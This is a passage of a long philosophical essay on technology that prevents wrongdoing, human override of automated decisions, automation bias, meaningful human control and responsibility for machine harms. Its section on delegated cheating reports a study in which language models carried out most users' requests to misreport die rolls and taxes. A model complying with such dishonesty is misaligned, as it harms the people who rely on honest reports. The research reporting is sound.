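These experiments show that people want control, not that it is valuable in itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about the experience machine, using wealth as an analogy. Most people want wealth, but it doesn't follow that someone who doesn't care about money is making a mistake. The better argument is that if many people want something for its own sake, the best explanation may be that it is worth wanting. That argument works only if the other explanations for the desire are worse.

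People may want control for several reasons other than valuing it for its own sake. In a study published in 1975, the psychologist Ellen Langer sold lottery tickets to office workers for a dollar each. Some chose their own ticket, and the seller gave the others one. When the seller later asked to buy the tickets back, the people who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average and the others $1.96, though every ticket had the same chance of winning. Perhaps the choosers felt luckier or had grown fond of their tickets, but it is hard to believe that choosing was itself worth almost seven dollars to them.

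A taste for control could also be left over from times when it served people well. For most of history, people who let strangers make their decisions usually did badly, because the strangers had their own interests. Those who strongly disliked depending on others would have done well, and they might still feel that dislike in a laboratory, where it only costs them money. In that case the preference would reflect the danger of relying on other people, and it would not be evidence about whether choosing has any worth.

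If people stop wanting to decide, that also doesn't show that deciding was worthless. Mill thought the greatest obstacle to his view was most people's indifference to individuality, which he took as a sign that they had too little of it. If a survey in 2050 found that nobody wanted to drive, the reason might be that driving never mattered much, or that people had forgotten what they liked about it.

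A person's preference counts for something even when nobody can prove that what they want is valuable. That is reason enough to let a man plan his own holiday badly. A driver who wants to keep control of the car on a public road needs a better reason. The best available reasons are the motorcyclist's: a skill she has worked at, and a way of living she would recognise as her own.

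## Should technology make wrongdoing impossible?

Even someone with a good reason to drive herself doesn't obviously need a car that can do 100 km/h past a school. Manufacturers could build cars that can't break the speed limit, and a few philosophers think the law should require this.

A state can punish speeding with a fine or a driving ban, or discourage it with speed bumps or a warning sound in the car. It can also make speeding impossible by requiring a limiter that the driver cannot override. Punishment and discouragement leave the decision with the driver, who can still speed if she accepts the consequences.

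### Speed limiters and alcohol interlocks

The speed assistance in new European cars discourages speeding but does not prevent it, because drivers can ignore or override every form of the assistance. They can also switch it off, though it comes back on whenever they restart the car.

Letting people override a safety system weakens it most where it would help most. In a British trial that Frank Lai and Oliver Carsten reported in 2012, 79 drivers used cars with a speed limiter they could override. They sped less with the limiter, but they tended to override it on the roads where it would have helped most, and the drivers who had the most safety to gain were among the most willing to override it.

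A limiter without an override should therefore save more lives. In *Need for speed?*, Petersen and Lippert-Rasmussen (2023) cite studies estimating that it would cut fatal crashes by 25 to 50%, and reduce crashes three to ten times as much as a system that only warns. They calculate that fitting every car in the EU would save between 7,500 and 15,000 lives a year, based on about 30,000 annual road deaths. That death toll is out of date. It is now about 20,000, so the same percentages give 5,000 to 10,000 lives saved.

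Researchers made these forecasts by measuring how much more slowly people drove in a few specially equipped cars, then estimating the crashes avoided from what they know about speed and crash risk. Lorries in the EU already have limiters that hold them to 90 km/h, but a fixed top speed doesn't stop a driver from doing 80 in a 50 zone.

Alcohol interlocks, which have been studied in ordinary use, require the driver to blow into a tube before the car will start, and usually again during the journey. Courts mostly order them for people convicted of drunk driving. A 2011 review by Randy Elder and colleagues found that re-arrests for drunk driving fell by a median of 67% while the interlock was in the car. After it was removed, re-arrests rose again to about the rate among offenders who had never had one. Elinore Kaufman and Douglas Wiebe compared American states in 2016 and found that requiring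 interlocks for everyone convicted of drunk driving was associated with 15% fewer deaths in alcohol-related crashes.

So the interlock kept many drunk people off the road without reforming them. That is disappointing if reform was the aim, but pedestrians were safer in the meantime.

### A limiter with no override

Petersen and Lippert-Rasmussen want all new cars, apart from police cars, ambulances and the like, to have limiters that drivers can't override. They argue from a general principle, on which the state ought to regulate how a product is made if four conditions hold:

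1. The regulation would significantly reduce the harm people do to others by using the product illegally, without causing comparable harm when people obey the law.
2. That use ought to be illegal.
3. The regulation leaves every significant lawful use of the product possible.
4. No other feasible method would reduce the harm more efficiently.

They think almost everybody should accept this, because it protects only third parties and takes away only what the law already forbids. If engineers invented a cheap computer for assault rifles that blocked any shot at an innocent person but allowed self-defence, it would be odd to let manufacturers go on selling rifles without it. An owner would lose only an option he had no right to use, though he might complain that he wanted an ordinary rifle and had no intention of shooting anyone.

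The most practical objection is that a speed limiter could leave a driver stuck beside a lorry with another car coming towards her. Petersen and Lippert-Rasmussen reply that drivers in simulators adapt to limiters by overtaking less. If overtaking still proved too dangerous, they would accept a limiter that let drivers go up to 15% over the speed limit. They also expect some people to tamper with the device, as young moped riders do, but too few to defeat its purpose.

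### The God Machine

In *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, Savulescu and Persson (2012) imagine a computer that monitors everyone's thoughts. When someone is about to decide to commit murder, torture or rape, the machine changes his mind or makes him forget the idea, and he never notices. It doesn't intervene in smaller wrongs such as petty theft, because interfering with people's freedom is itself bad and only preventing a greater evil can justify it. Savulescu and Persson don't expect anyone to build the machine soon, if ever. They ask whether people have a good reason to find it so repellent.

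Persson and Savulescu's argument that the God Machine leaves most people free borrows from a thought experiment by the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Suppose a woman decides to own up to a mistake at work. Unknown to her, a device in her brain would have changed her decision if she had been about to lie, but she wasn't, so it did nothing. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) say she deserves as much praise as anyone else who owns up, since she did it for the same reasons. The God Machine would likewise do nothing to people who never come close to deciding to kill.

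The bioethicist John Harris has been their most persistent critic. *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (Harris, 2010) takes its main idea from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, where God says he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris thinks goodness has to be a choice, and that a person who can't do wrong isn't choosing. "There is no virtue in doing what you must", he writes. He objects to making an act impossible, but not to laws, which make it wrong and give people reasons to refrain.

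In *Moral Blindness* (2016), Harris gives the example of a woman whose passport the government has secretly cancelled. She never tries to travel, so she never finds out, but she has still lost something. He also cites John Locke's case of a man who happily stays in a room without knowing it is locked. The man stays voluntarily but isn't at liberty to leave.

Both sides seem to be right, because they mean different things by freedom. Persson and Savulescu ask whether a person acted for her own reasons, and an idle machine doesn't affect that. Harris asks what else she could have done, and the machine does reduce her options. But it matters which option she loses, because nobody has a right to commit murder, whereas the woman with the passport had a right to travel and might well have wanted to.

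*Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* points out that Harris sometimes values the freedom to fall because autonomy requires it, and sometimes because virtue does. The claim about virtue is difficult to apply to the God Machine, since hardly anyone earns praise for not murdering their neighbours. People could still be brave, generous and honest, or fail to be, because the machine wouldn't stop them from lying or ignoring a friend in trouble.

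A problem does arise if people know the machine exists. Young (2020), in *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment*, doubts that anyone could then deserve credit for refraining from a terrible act, or that others could confidently give it. Suppose a man is furious with his brother one evening and calm the next morning. He can't tell whether he mastered his anger or the machine removed it, so even if he did master it, he can never know that he deserves credit.

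In *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, Robert Sparrow objects on political grounds that the God Machine would take away people's freedom altogether, even though he is one of the two philosophers who called human drivers "drunk robots" and defended a ban on manual driving. He uses Philip Pettit's example of a slave whose kind master never interferes with him. The slave isn't free, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. Equipment that can remove the intention to murder could remove other intentions too, so whoever controls it has power over everybody, even if they never abuse it.

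This objection seems harder to answer than Harris's, because it doesn't rest on the value of being able to murder. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could regularly review the machine. Sparrow's reply to that kind of proposal is that a society would need very strong democratic institutions before it could safely trust a government with such power, and one that had them might be able to deal with its problems without the machine.

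### Locks, walls and victims

Harris's argument also has to account for the harm to victims. Douglas (2013), in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, compares it to the free-will defence in theology, which says that God allows people to do evil because their freedom to do it is worth more than the harm. Persson and Savulescu answer with Ivan Karamazov, the character in Dostoevsky's novel who describes parents torturing their small daughter and asks why anyone should know good and evil if that knowledge requires such suffering. Harris thinks people learn from their moral mistakes, but the girl gains nothing from what her parents learn, and Persson and Savulescu say people can learn from lesser wrongs such as tax evasion.

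Harris says he would not want to give up freedom for survival. A person may make that choice about his own life, but in a murder the victim loses her life while the murderer keeps his freedom.

People also stop each other from doing wrong all the time, without worrying that they are spoiling anybody's chance to be good. In the same 2010 paper, Harris praises Jasper Schuringa, the passenger who overpowered a man trying to blow up a plane with 290 people on board. Schuringa took away the bomber's freedom to carry out his plan. Locks and the barriers that keep cars out of pedestrian streets also take away people's freedom to do wrong. Petersen and Lippert-Rasmussen add the example of taking tax out of wages before workers are paid, which leaves them little chance to cheat.

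All of these prevent an act without changing what the person wants. The bomber on the plane still wanted to kill the passengers, knew that someone had stopped him, and could later regret the attempt or not. The God Machine would have changed what he wanted. So locks and walls are a good precedent for speed limiters and interlocks, but a poor one for a machine that changes people's intentions.

The argument about idle devices has the opposite limitation. It suits the God Machine, which would never need to act on most people, but a speed limiter would act on ordinary drivers nearly every day because they speed. A driver who tries to do 65 but is held at 50 by his car deserves no praise for keeping to the limit. The best defence of the limiter is that pedestrians' safety matters more than his good character.

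### Doing right without having to

The legal scholar Roger Brownsword worries less about single acts than about what happens to a community. He calls control through design "technological management", or in earlier work "techno-regulation". A driver near a school might slow down for the children's safety when she sees a sign, or to avoid a fine when she sees a speed camera. A speed limiter gives her no reason to slow down, because it leaves her no choice. Brownsword fears that people governed like this will lose the practice of doing right because it is right. In a 2005 article that Petersen and Lippert-Rasmussen quote, he says they would be "no longer active participants in a moral community".

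Petersen and Lippert-Rasmussen reply that a driver with a limiter still has plenty of moral decisions to make, such as how closely to follow the car in front and whether to look at her phone. They also think Brownsword's argument has unacceptable implications. If removing a harmful option makes people less moral, then adding one should make them more moral. Manufacturers should then build cars that can smash through the barriers around pedestrian streets, so that drivers can show virtue by choosing not to.

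That is a good reply to an objection about a single device. It is weaker if Brownsword is worried about the combined effect of many, since a community whose moral habits survive one limiter could still lose them after adopting a thousand such devices. But it isn't clear how anyone would tell when there were too many.

He may also overrate the alternatives, since punishment can evidently weaken moral motives too. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), studied Israeli day-care centres that began fining parents who collected their children late. Late arrivals roughly doubled and stayed high after the fine ended. Apparently, parents had come on time partly out of consideration for the staff, but the fine made them feel they were paying for a service.

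The interlock studies offer a little evidence on whether prevention weakens self-restraint. If relying on the device had weakened drivers' restraint, they should have reoffended more than other offenders after giving it back, but they reoffended at about the same rate. People convicted of drunk driving may not have had much restraint to lose, though, so the result might not hold for everyone else.

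Sometimes people want to make their own wrongdoing impossible. A man who knows he makes bad decisions after four beers might pay for an alcohol interlock in his car, as Ulysses had himself tied to the mast. Sparrow accepts that people may bind their later selves in this way, within limits, because nobody else then has power over them. Harris's argument looks weak here too, because the man did choose to do right when he was sober.

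### When the rule is wrong

Harris and Brownsword would object to speed limiters even if every limit were perfect and every car read it correctly. Many other people doubt limiters only because the rules and the software can make mistakes.

Suppose a man is driving his wife, who is bleeding heavily, to a hospital 10 km away. At 50 km/h the trip takes 12 minutes, and at 80 it takes seven and a half. He wants to speed because he thinks it is right in this case, and courts in many countries could excuse him. If so, a strict limiter blocks a significant lawful use of the car, and Petersen and Lippert-Rasmussen's third condition fails. The 15% margin they would allow saves him only about a minute and a half. They could reply that such trips are rare and that frightened drivers crash, so the limiter would still save far more people than it killed. That is probably true, but they would have to give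 up the claim that the limiter takes away only what the law forbids.

An emergency button would help. The car could let him speed for ten minutes and report it, and he could explain himself afterwards. Speeding would then be possible again, though few people would press the button just because they were late for work.

The software can also misread the rule. EU approval tests let a speed-assistance system pass if it shows the right limit over at least 90% of the test distance. That is good enough for a warning sound, because a driver can ignore a false warning. But if her car applies a slip road's 30 km/h sign to the motorway, a limiter she can't override will slow her to 30 km/h among lorries doing 90 km/h. A government that wanted strict limiters would first have to demand much better accuracy.

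An unjust law is a worse problem, because the machine may apply it perfectly. In December 1955 Rosa Parks refused to give up her seat to a white passenger on a bus in Montgomery, Alabama. The police arrested her, Black residents boycotted the buses for over a year, and by the end of 1956 the Supreme Court had ended segregation on them. If the front seats had been behind a gate that opened only for white passengers, she could not have broken the rule and the police would not have arrested her. People could still have marched and boycotted, but civil disobedience works partly by making officials enforce a bad law against someone in public.

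Petersen and Lippert-Rasmussen's principle rules out such a gate because it covers only acts that ought to be illegal. But the people who apply the principle have to judge which acts those are, and officials in Montgomery thought that sitting in the wrong seat was one of them. A speed limiter is much less likely to block justified protest, because hardly anyone has needed to break a speed limit to protest against injustice. The danger grows with the number of laws a government enforces through the design of technology.

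The God Machine wouldn't have stopped Parks, because it prevents only the gravest acts. But its designers could still be wrong about which grave acts to prevent. In July 1944 German officers tried to kill Hitler with a bomb. He survived, but the bomb killed four other people, including a stenographer. Many people admire the attempt. Persson and Savulescu would let an elected assembly revise most of the machine's rules, but the ban on killing innocent people would be permanent, and the machine would change the minds of any members about to lift it. They defend this by pointing out that democracies make mistakes, citing Hitler's rise to power in 1933. On a strict reading, the same ban would have protected him in 1944, and no later assembly could have relaxed it.

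## Who should have the last word, and who answers for the result?

A machine that nobody can overrule will apply a bad rule as reliably as a good one. The usual compromise is to let the machine propose a decision and give a person the power to override it. Many people want that power. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) introduced 121 people to three AI advisers and asked which, if any, they would use for new tasks. Participants rejected all three 12% of the time when the adviser would only give advice, and 38% of the time when it would act on their behalf.

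Keeping the last word feels safe, but whether it leads to fewer mistakes depends on which of the machine's decisions people change.

### When an override helps

Suppose a machine makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 900 right. A person reviews them and reverses 100. If the machine was right in 60 of those, she makes 60 right decisions wrong and corrects 40 wrong ones, so the number of right decisions falls to 880, or 88%. If it was right in only 30, she makes 30 wrong and corrects 70, and the number rises to 940, or 94%.

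More generally, let *A* be the number of cases the machine gets right, *k* the number the person overrides, and *q* the share of those overrides in which she is right. The number of right answers becomes

*A* + *qk* − (1 − *q*)*k* = *A* + (2*q* − 1)*k*

This is larger than *A* only if *q* is more than a half. Her accuracy across all 1,000 cases doesn't appear in the formula, so a doctor who would get only 70% right on her own can still improve on a machine that gets 90% right, if she overrides it only where it is probably wrong.

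Finding those cases is difficult. The machine in the example is wrong 10% of the time, so someone who overrode it at random would be right in about 10 of her 100 overrides and would reduce accuracy to 82%. To break even, she has to pick cases in which it is wrong half the time, which is five times its usual rate. If the machine were 99% accurate, that would be fifty times its usual rate. It would make only 10 mistakes in 1,000 cases, so overriding it more than 20 times would reduce accuracy even if she caught every mistake.

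The threshold of a half assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If missing a cancer does ten times as much harm as ordering an unnecessary test, a radiologist who changes "no cancer" to "cancer" does more good than harm as long as she is right more than one time in eleven. Changing "cancer" to "no cancer" does more good than harm only if she is right more than ten times in eleven. So it can make sense to let a person override a machine freely in one direction and hardly at all in the other.

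### Teams that do worse than the machine

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. On average, the combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

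The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, working together beat both by an average of 0.46. When the AI did better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own by 0.54.

Using the same experimental design, one group of researchers found that adding people to an AI lowered accuracy on one task and raised it on another. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. People would cause that drop from 73% to 69% if they reversed the AI's answer in a fifth of cases and were right in 40% of those. In identifying birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

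That is a problem for the usual compromise, because people mostly want an override on machines that decide better than they do, and an override tends to do harm in those cases. The results varied a lot around the average, though, and the experiments all date from before the middle of 2023. In more than 95% of the combinations, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Only three experiments divided the work in advance so that each partner did the parts it was better at. Their results were slightly positive on average, but three experiments are far too few to support a conclusion.

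*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 randomised trial that found a similar problem among 50 doctors. Those who could consult a language model scored 76% on written cases, against 74% for those who couldn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors with access may have gained so little because they ignored good advice or asked the model poor questions.

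### Following bad advice

Other people show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, from errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the software didn't flag it.

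*Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured the first kind. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

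Following the suggestions blindly would have given the right rating in 28 of those 40 cases, or 70%. On the study's figures, an inexperienced radiologist with the last word would be right in about 62% of cases, which is worse than following the suggestions, and a very experienced one in about 71%, which is barely better. A product that hospitals use would presumably be wrong less often than this one, but rarer mistakes may be harder to catch.

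*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found in an experiment on AI-assisted pathology that time pressure makes people follow the machine more closely. Experience made people rely on the machine less, which protects them from bad advice but can lead them to reject good advice.

Having software explain its recommendations doesn't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes makes people trust wrong recommendations more, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found that neither explanations nor confidence levels made a detectable difference to how well people and AI did together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggests giving users accurate expectations of how a system performs, and notes that the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

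### The supervisor's job

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what happens to people who supervise automatic equipment. Engineers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to operators. The operators lose the routine work that kept them in practice but still have to handle emergencies, when something unusual has gone wrong and they have little time to understand it. Between emergencies, they have to watch a process in which almost nothing happens. Bainbridge cited research suggesting that even highly motivated people can't do this well for more than about half an hour.

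She also noticed a problem with asking people to check a machine that decides better than they do. If engineers gave it the job because it can weigh more information more quickly than a person can, the operator can't check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Partly automated cars put ordinary drivers in this position. In May 2016 a man in Florida died when his Tesla, steered by its Autopilot system, hit a lorry crossing the road. Neither he nor the car braked. Banks, Shaw and Large report in *Keeping the Driver in the Loop* that the car had detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds in 37 minutes, although Autopilot told drivers to keep them there. The road-safety regulator attributed the crash to human error. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, also criticised Tesla's design for letting him go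 so long without paying attention.

An attentive driver may still be too slow. Banks and colleagues cite studies in which drivers took from 1.2 to 15 seconds to respond to an emergency in a partly automated car. At 110 km/h, a car covers 460 metres in 15 seconds. After taking over, some drivers needed another 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily. Pilots sometimes use "command by negation", in which the machine announces what it is about to do and goes ahead unless they object. *Driving Into the Future* considers this for cars, but concludes that drivers will eventually have too little time even to object.

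Staying ready to take over becomes harder as the car improves. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, cite German figures of about one injury accident per 1.46 million kilometres. If a car drives itself that safely and its owner covers 15,000 km a year, she would have to watch the road for about 97 years, on average, to be ready for one such accident. A worse car would need her help more often, which might keep her more alert.

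Banks and colleagues conclude that drivers must stay involved at all times as long as a car depends on them. The alternative is a car that doesn't depend on a driver at all, like Waymo's taxis. A car should not leave its driver idle for an hour and then require her to take over within two seconds to avoid a fatal crash.

### Pilots and their computers

Aircraft makers have disagreed for decades about whether pilots should be able to exceed the computer's limits. Airbus builds hard limits into its modern airliners. In normal operation, the computers stop the plane from banking more than 67 degrees or climbing so steeply that it stalls, however far the pilot moves the stick. Boeing's 777 and 787 have soft limits. The controls become heavier as the plane approaches the edge of safe flight, but a pilot who pushes hard enough can go past it.

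Airbus's approach helps a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead. She can pull the stick all the way back and get nearly the steepest safe climb without worrying about a stall. Boeing's approach suits emergencies the engineers didn't foresee, when a pilot might reasonably risk overstressing the plane to avoid hitting the ground.

Accidents give some support to each side. When Chesley Sullenberger landed an Airbus on the Hudson River in 2009, the software kept the plane from stalling while he held the nose up, but it also weakened his final attempt to raise the nose. Three months earlier, false sensor readings had led the computers of a Qantas Airbus to push its nose down twice in mid-flight. The captain pulled back on the stick, but this had no effect at first, and more than 100 people were hurt.

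Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, show that formal authority over a machine can be of little use. Software that relied on a single faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down, and 346 people died. The pilots were allowed to overrule the software, but before the first crash Boeing hadn't told them it existed. The second crew knew about it and switched it off, but the plane was then flying too fast for them to move the tail controls by hand.

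In some emergencies, the machine should have the last word even over a competent person. In 2002, two planes were on course to collide over Überlingen, Germany. Their collision-avoidance systems told one crew to climb and the other to descend. An air traffic controller, who didn't know this, told the first crew to descend. They obeyed him, so both planes descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. The systems' advice works only if both crews follow it, so international rules now require pilots to follow the system when it conflicts with the controller. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) note in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that pilots can still override the system in some circumstances, such as when the other pilot is plainly ignoring it.

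### Control with nobody at the wheel

If a person with an override can lack any real control, what does real control require? Campaigners and diplomats worried about autonomous weapons began calling for "meaningful human control" but didn't agree on what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give two conditions for it.

They call the first condition *tracking*. The system has to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation, and it would have to respond differently if those reasons were different. Their example of failure is a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies. It did very well, but only because it was detecting the snow behind most of the wolves, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

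The second condition is *tracing*. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be able to understand what it can do, and must also understand that others may rightly blame them for its effects. Someone who knows the system's weaknesses but thinks safety is another department's job doesn't qualify, and neither does someone who accepts the blame but overestimates the system.

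This idea is broader than the power to decide a particular case, and a driverless taxi could satisfy it with nobody at the wheel. The car would have to stop for a child, obey traffic law, give way to an ambulance and take the passenger where she wants to go. The company would need engineers and managers who knew when the car was likely to fail, accepted that they were answerable for it, and could take it off the road. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, the car can follow the reasons of its designers or of legislators instead of an operator's.

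A human supervisor may not have meaningful control over a machine. Armed forces often require only that an operator be involved, but according to *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* that rule is too loose, because operators have little time, often have incomplete information and tend to accept passively what the machine proposes. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. Its sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the crash, but the software kept changing how it classified her and didn't predict her path. The test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was there to prevent such a crash, but she was looking down at her phone. Uber hadn't made sure she stayed alert, and had recently reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one.

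In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) finds a gap in the tracking condition, which is that the relevant reasons sometimes don't favour one option. A car stuck behind a slow cyclist could wait for two minutes or overtake with a narrow but legal margin, and there may be no common scale on which to compare the passenger's time with the cyclist's comfort. The software will do one or the other, but nobody's reasons will have determined which. A company could partly address this by openly choosing a policy, such as always waiting, so that a person has at least made the choice.

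Meaningful human control also doesn't guarantee good behaviour or put the right person in charge. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses a weapon to commit a war crime has the weapon under control. If a taxi company's managers meet both conditions for such control, the car is under human control even though neither the passenger nor the pedestrian controls it.

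### Harm with nobody to blame

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines which learn from experience would create what he called a responsibility gap. Berber (2023), in *Automated decision-making and the problem of evil*, sets out the argument in two premises and a conclusion:

1. People aren't responsible for what they can't control.
2. The makers and users of a learning machine can't control what it does.
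3. So they aren't responsible for what it does.

The machine isn't responsible either, since it has no conscience and nobody can meaningfully punish it. Robert Sparrow similarly argued in 2007 that if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime, it could be unfair to blame the programmer, the commander or the weapon, so armies shouldn't use such weapons.

The second premise is too strong. An engineer can't predict each decision, but she can test the machine, limit where it operates and withdraw it if it performs badly. A dog's owner can't predict every bite, yet people blame him for letting a dangerous dog loose near a playground. Matthias's argument works better for harm that occurs after everyone has taken reasonable care.

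Berber raises a different worry, known as the problem of many hands. Engineers built the system, officials approved it and a doctor followed its advice, and each can blame the others. The problem is older than computers, but it gets worse when the doctor can truthfully say that the software is usually more accurate than she is.

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher predicted that people would still want to punish somebody when a robot caused harm. If a robot kills a child, her parents may want someone to suffer for it but find nobody who deserves to. He feared that courts would pick scapegoats or that people would lose faith in the law, but added that anyone who opposes punishing people for its own sake might welcome the gap.

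The supervisor is the most likely scapegoat. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber over Herzberg's death, while Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Some blame was fair because she had neglected a job she was paid to do, but it would be much less fair to blame the owner of a car that almost never needs help.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin think the law can require the driver of a self-driving car to watch the road and intervene, as long as this reduces accidents and the driver has a real chance of preventing them. Once people typically can't react in time, a court that convicts an owner for failing to intervene falsely blames her, which Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin call defamation by the state. A duty to intervene would also prevent people who can't drive from using these cars.

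They would instead make the users of driverless cars pay collectively for the harm the cars do, through a tax or compulsory insurance. Each user has imposed a similar small risk on other people, and the one whose car hits somebody has only been unlucky. Manufacturers would have limited liability, so that they had a reason to keep improving their cars without being deterred from making them. A firm that knowingly sold a dangerous car would lose that protection.

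A legislature can also decide before a crash happens who will answer for it. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a company to take responsibility for each self-driving vehicle, and generally protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for how the vehicle drives itself. The government is bringing the Act into force in stages. Under an earlier British law, the insurer compensates the victim first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

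Liability of this kind closes most of the gap that matters in practice, because it compensates victims and gives companies a reason to prevent crashes. It doesn't give the grieving parents in Danaher's example someone to blame, but the present system doesn't always either. When a careful driver hits a child who runs out from between parked cars, most people accept that nobody was at fault.

*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) separates blame from the ability to explain what a system did and from the active duty to stop it doing harm. An insurance fund could compensate every victim promptly even if nobody at the company understood why its cars kept hitting people. Regulators therefore need powers to demand an explanation and to take the cars off the road, as well as someone to hold liable for compensation.

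### Cheating at one remove

Unclear responsibility can also be convenient. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked people to report ten die rolls and paid them one cent per point reported, so they could earn more by lying. About 95% of those who did their own reporting were honest.

Others had a machine report for them. About 75% were honest when they had to write explicit rules, such as "if the die shows 2, report 2". About half were honest when they chose one of three sets of examples for the machine to learn from, and about 15% when they only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

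The last figure may exaggerate the effect, because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so someone who left it near the middle out of indecision would have counted as a partial cheat. But in the other conditions too, people clearly cheated more when they could get a dishonest result without spelling out the lie.

In two further studies, people wrote instructions in ordinary English for a human or a language model. They were not significantly more likely to request cheating from a machine than from a human in a die-roll task, and the difference was small in a tax-reporting task. So vague instructions seem to matter more than whether the helper is a machine.

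Human helpers carried out only about 25 to 40% of requests to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models carried out about 60% of such requests in the tax task and 95% in the die-roll task. All four models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions reduced cheating the most, while a general reminder about honesty had little effect on three of the four models.

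The sums were tiny, at most 60 cents for the die rolls, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to business. The practical lesson still seems sound. A landlord who tells pricing software to maximise rent, and doesn't ask how, should answer for the result much as if he had chosen the method himself, because otherwise the law would reward people for keeping their instructions vague.

### What European law requires

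Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These include many systems used in hiring, lending, policing and medical devices. The overseers must be able to understand what a system can and can't do, interpret its output, decide not to use it, override or reverse its decisions, and stop it safely. Article 14 also says that they should remain aware of automation bias. When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, two competent people must normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

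These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Cars are mostly outside Article 14 because the EU regulates them separately, though the Commission has to take the article's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

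Article 14 of the EU AI Act is better than simply requiring a human in the loop, because it also addresses whether the overseer understands the system and can stop it. But telling people about automation bias may do little to reduce it, and the article doesn't require anyone to show that overrides improve the results.

A hospital could find out fairly cheaply whether its radiologists are usually right when they reject the software's reading. It could record every such case and later check which of them was right. If the radiologists were right in only 30% of those cases, and their mistakes were no less harmful than the software's, the hospital should give them better training or fewer chances to override it. A bank, however, would have the same problem as the research on bail, because it never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid their loans.

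## What is owed to the person the decision is about?

A bank checking its lending software wants to know how many good borrowers the software turns away, but a woman who has been refused a loan wants to know why, and she may feel wronged even if the refusal was correct. Suppose a machine refuses someone a loan, parole or an operation, and a good loan officer, judge or doctor with the same file would have done the same. That person is no worse off because a machine decided, so any complaint has to be about who made the decision, or how.

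### Weizenbaum, Moor and Kuflik

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning what people typed into questions. He was alarmed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped such programs could treat patients. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that computers should not do certain tasks even if they can. He objected above all to using them for work that calls for respect and understanding between people, such as a judge's or a therapist's.

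He had two reasons. The first was that computers lack wisdom, because they have never lived a human life and don't know what prison or a divorce is like. A better computer might make up for this, at least by predicting as well as someone who did know. The second was that a person in trouble needs a response from a fellow human being, which a computer can't give however much it improves. Only the second reason supports his claim that it doesn't matter how able the computer is.

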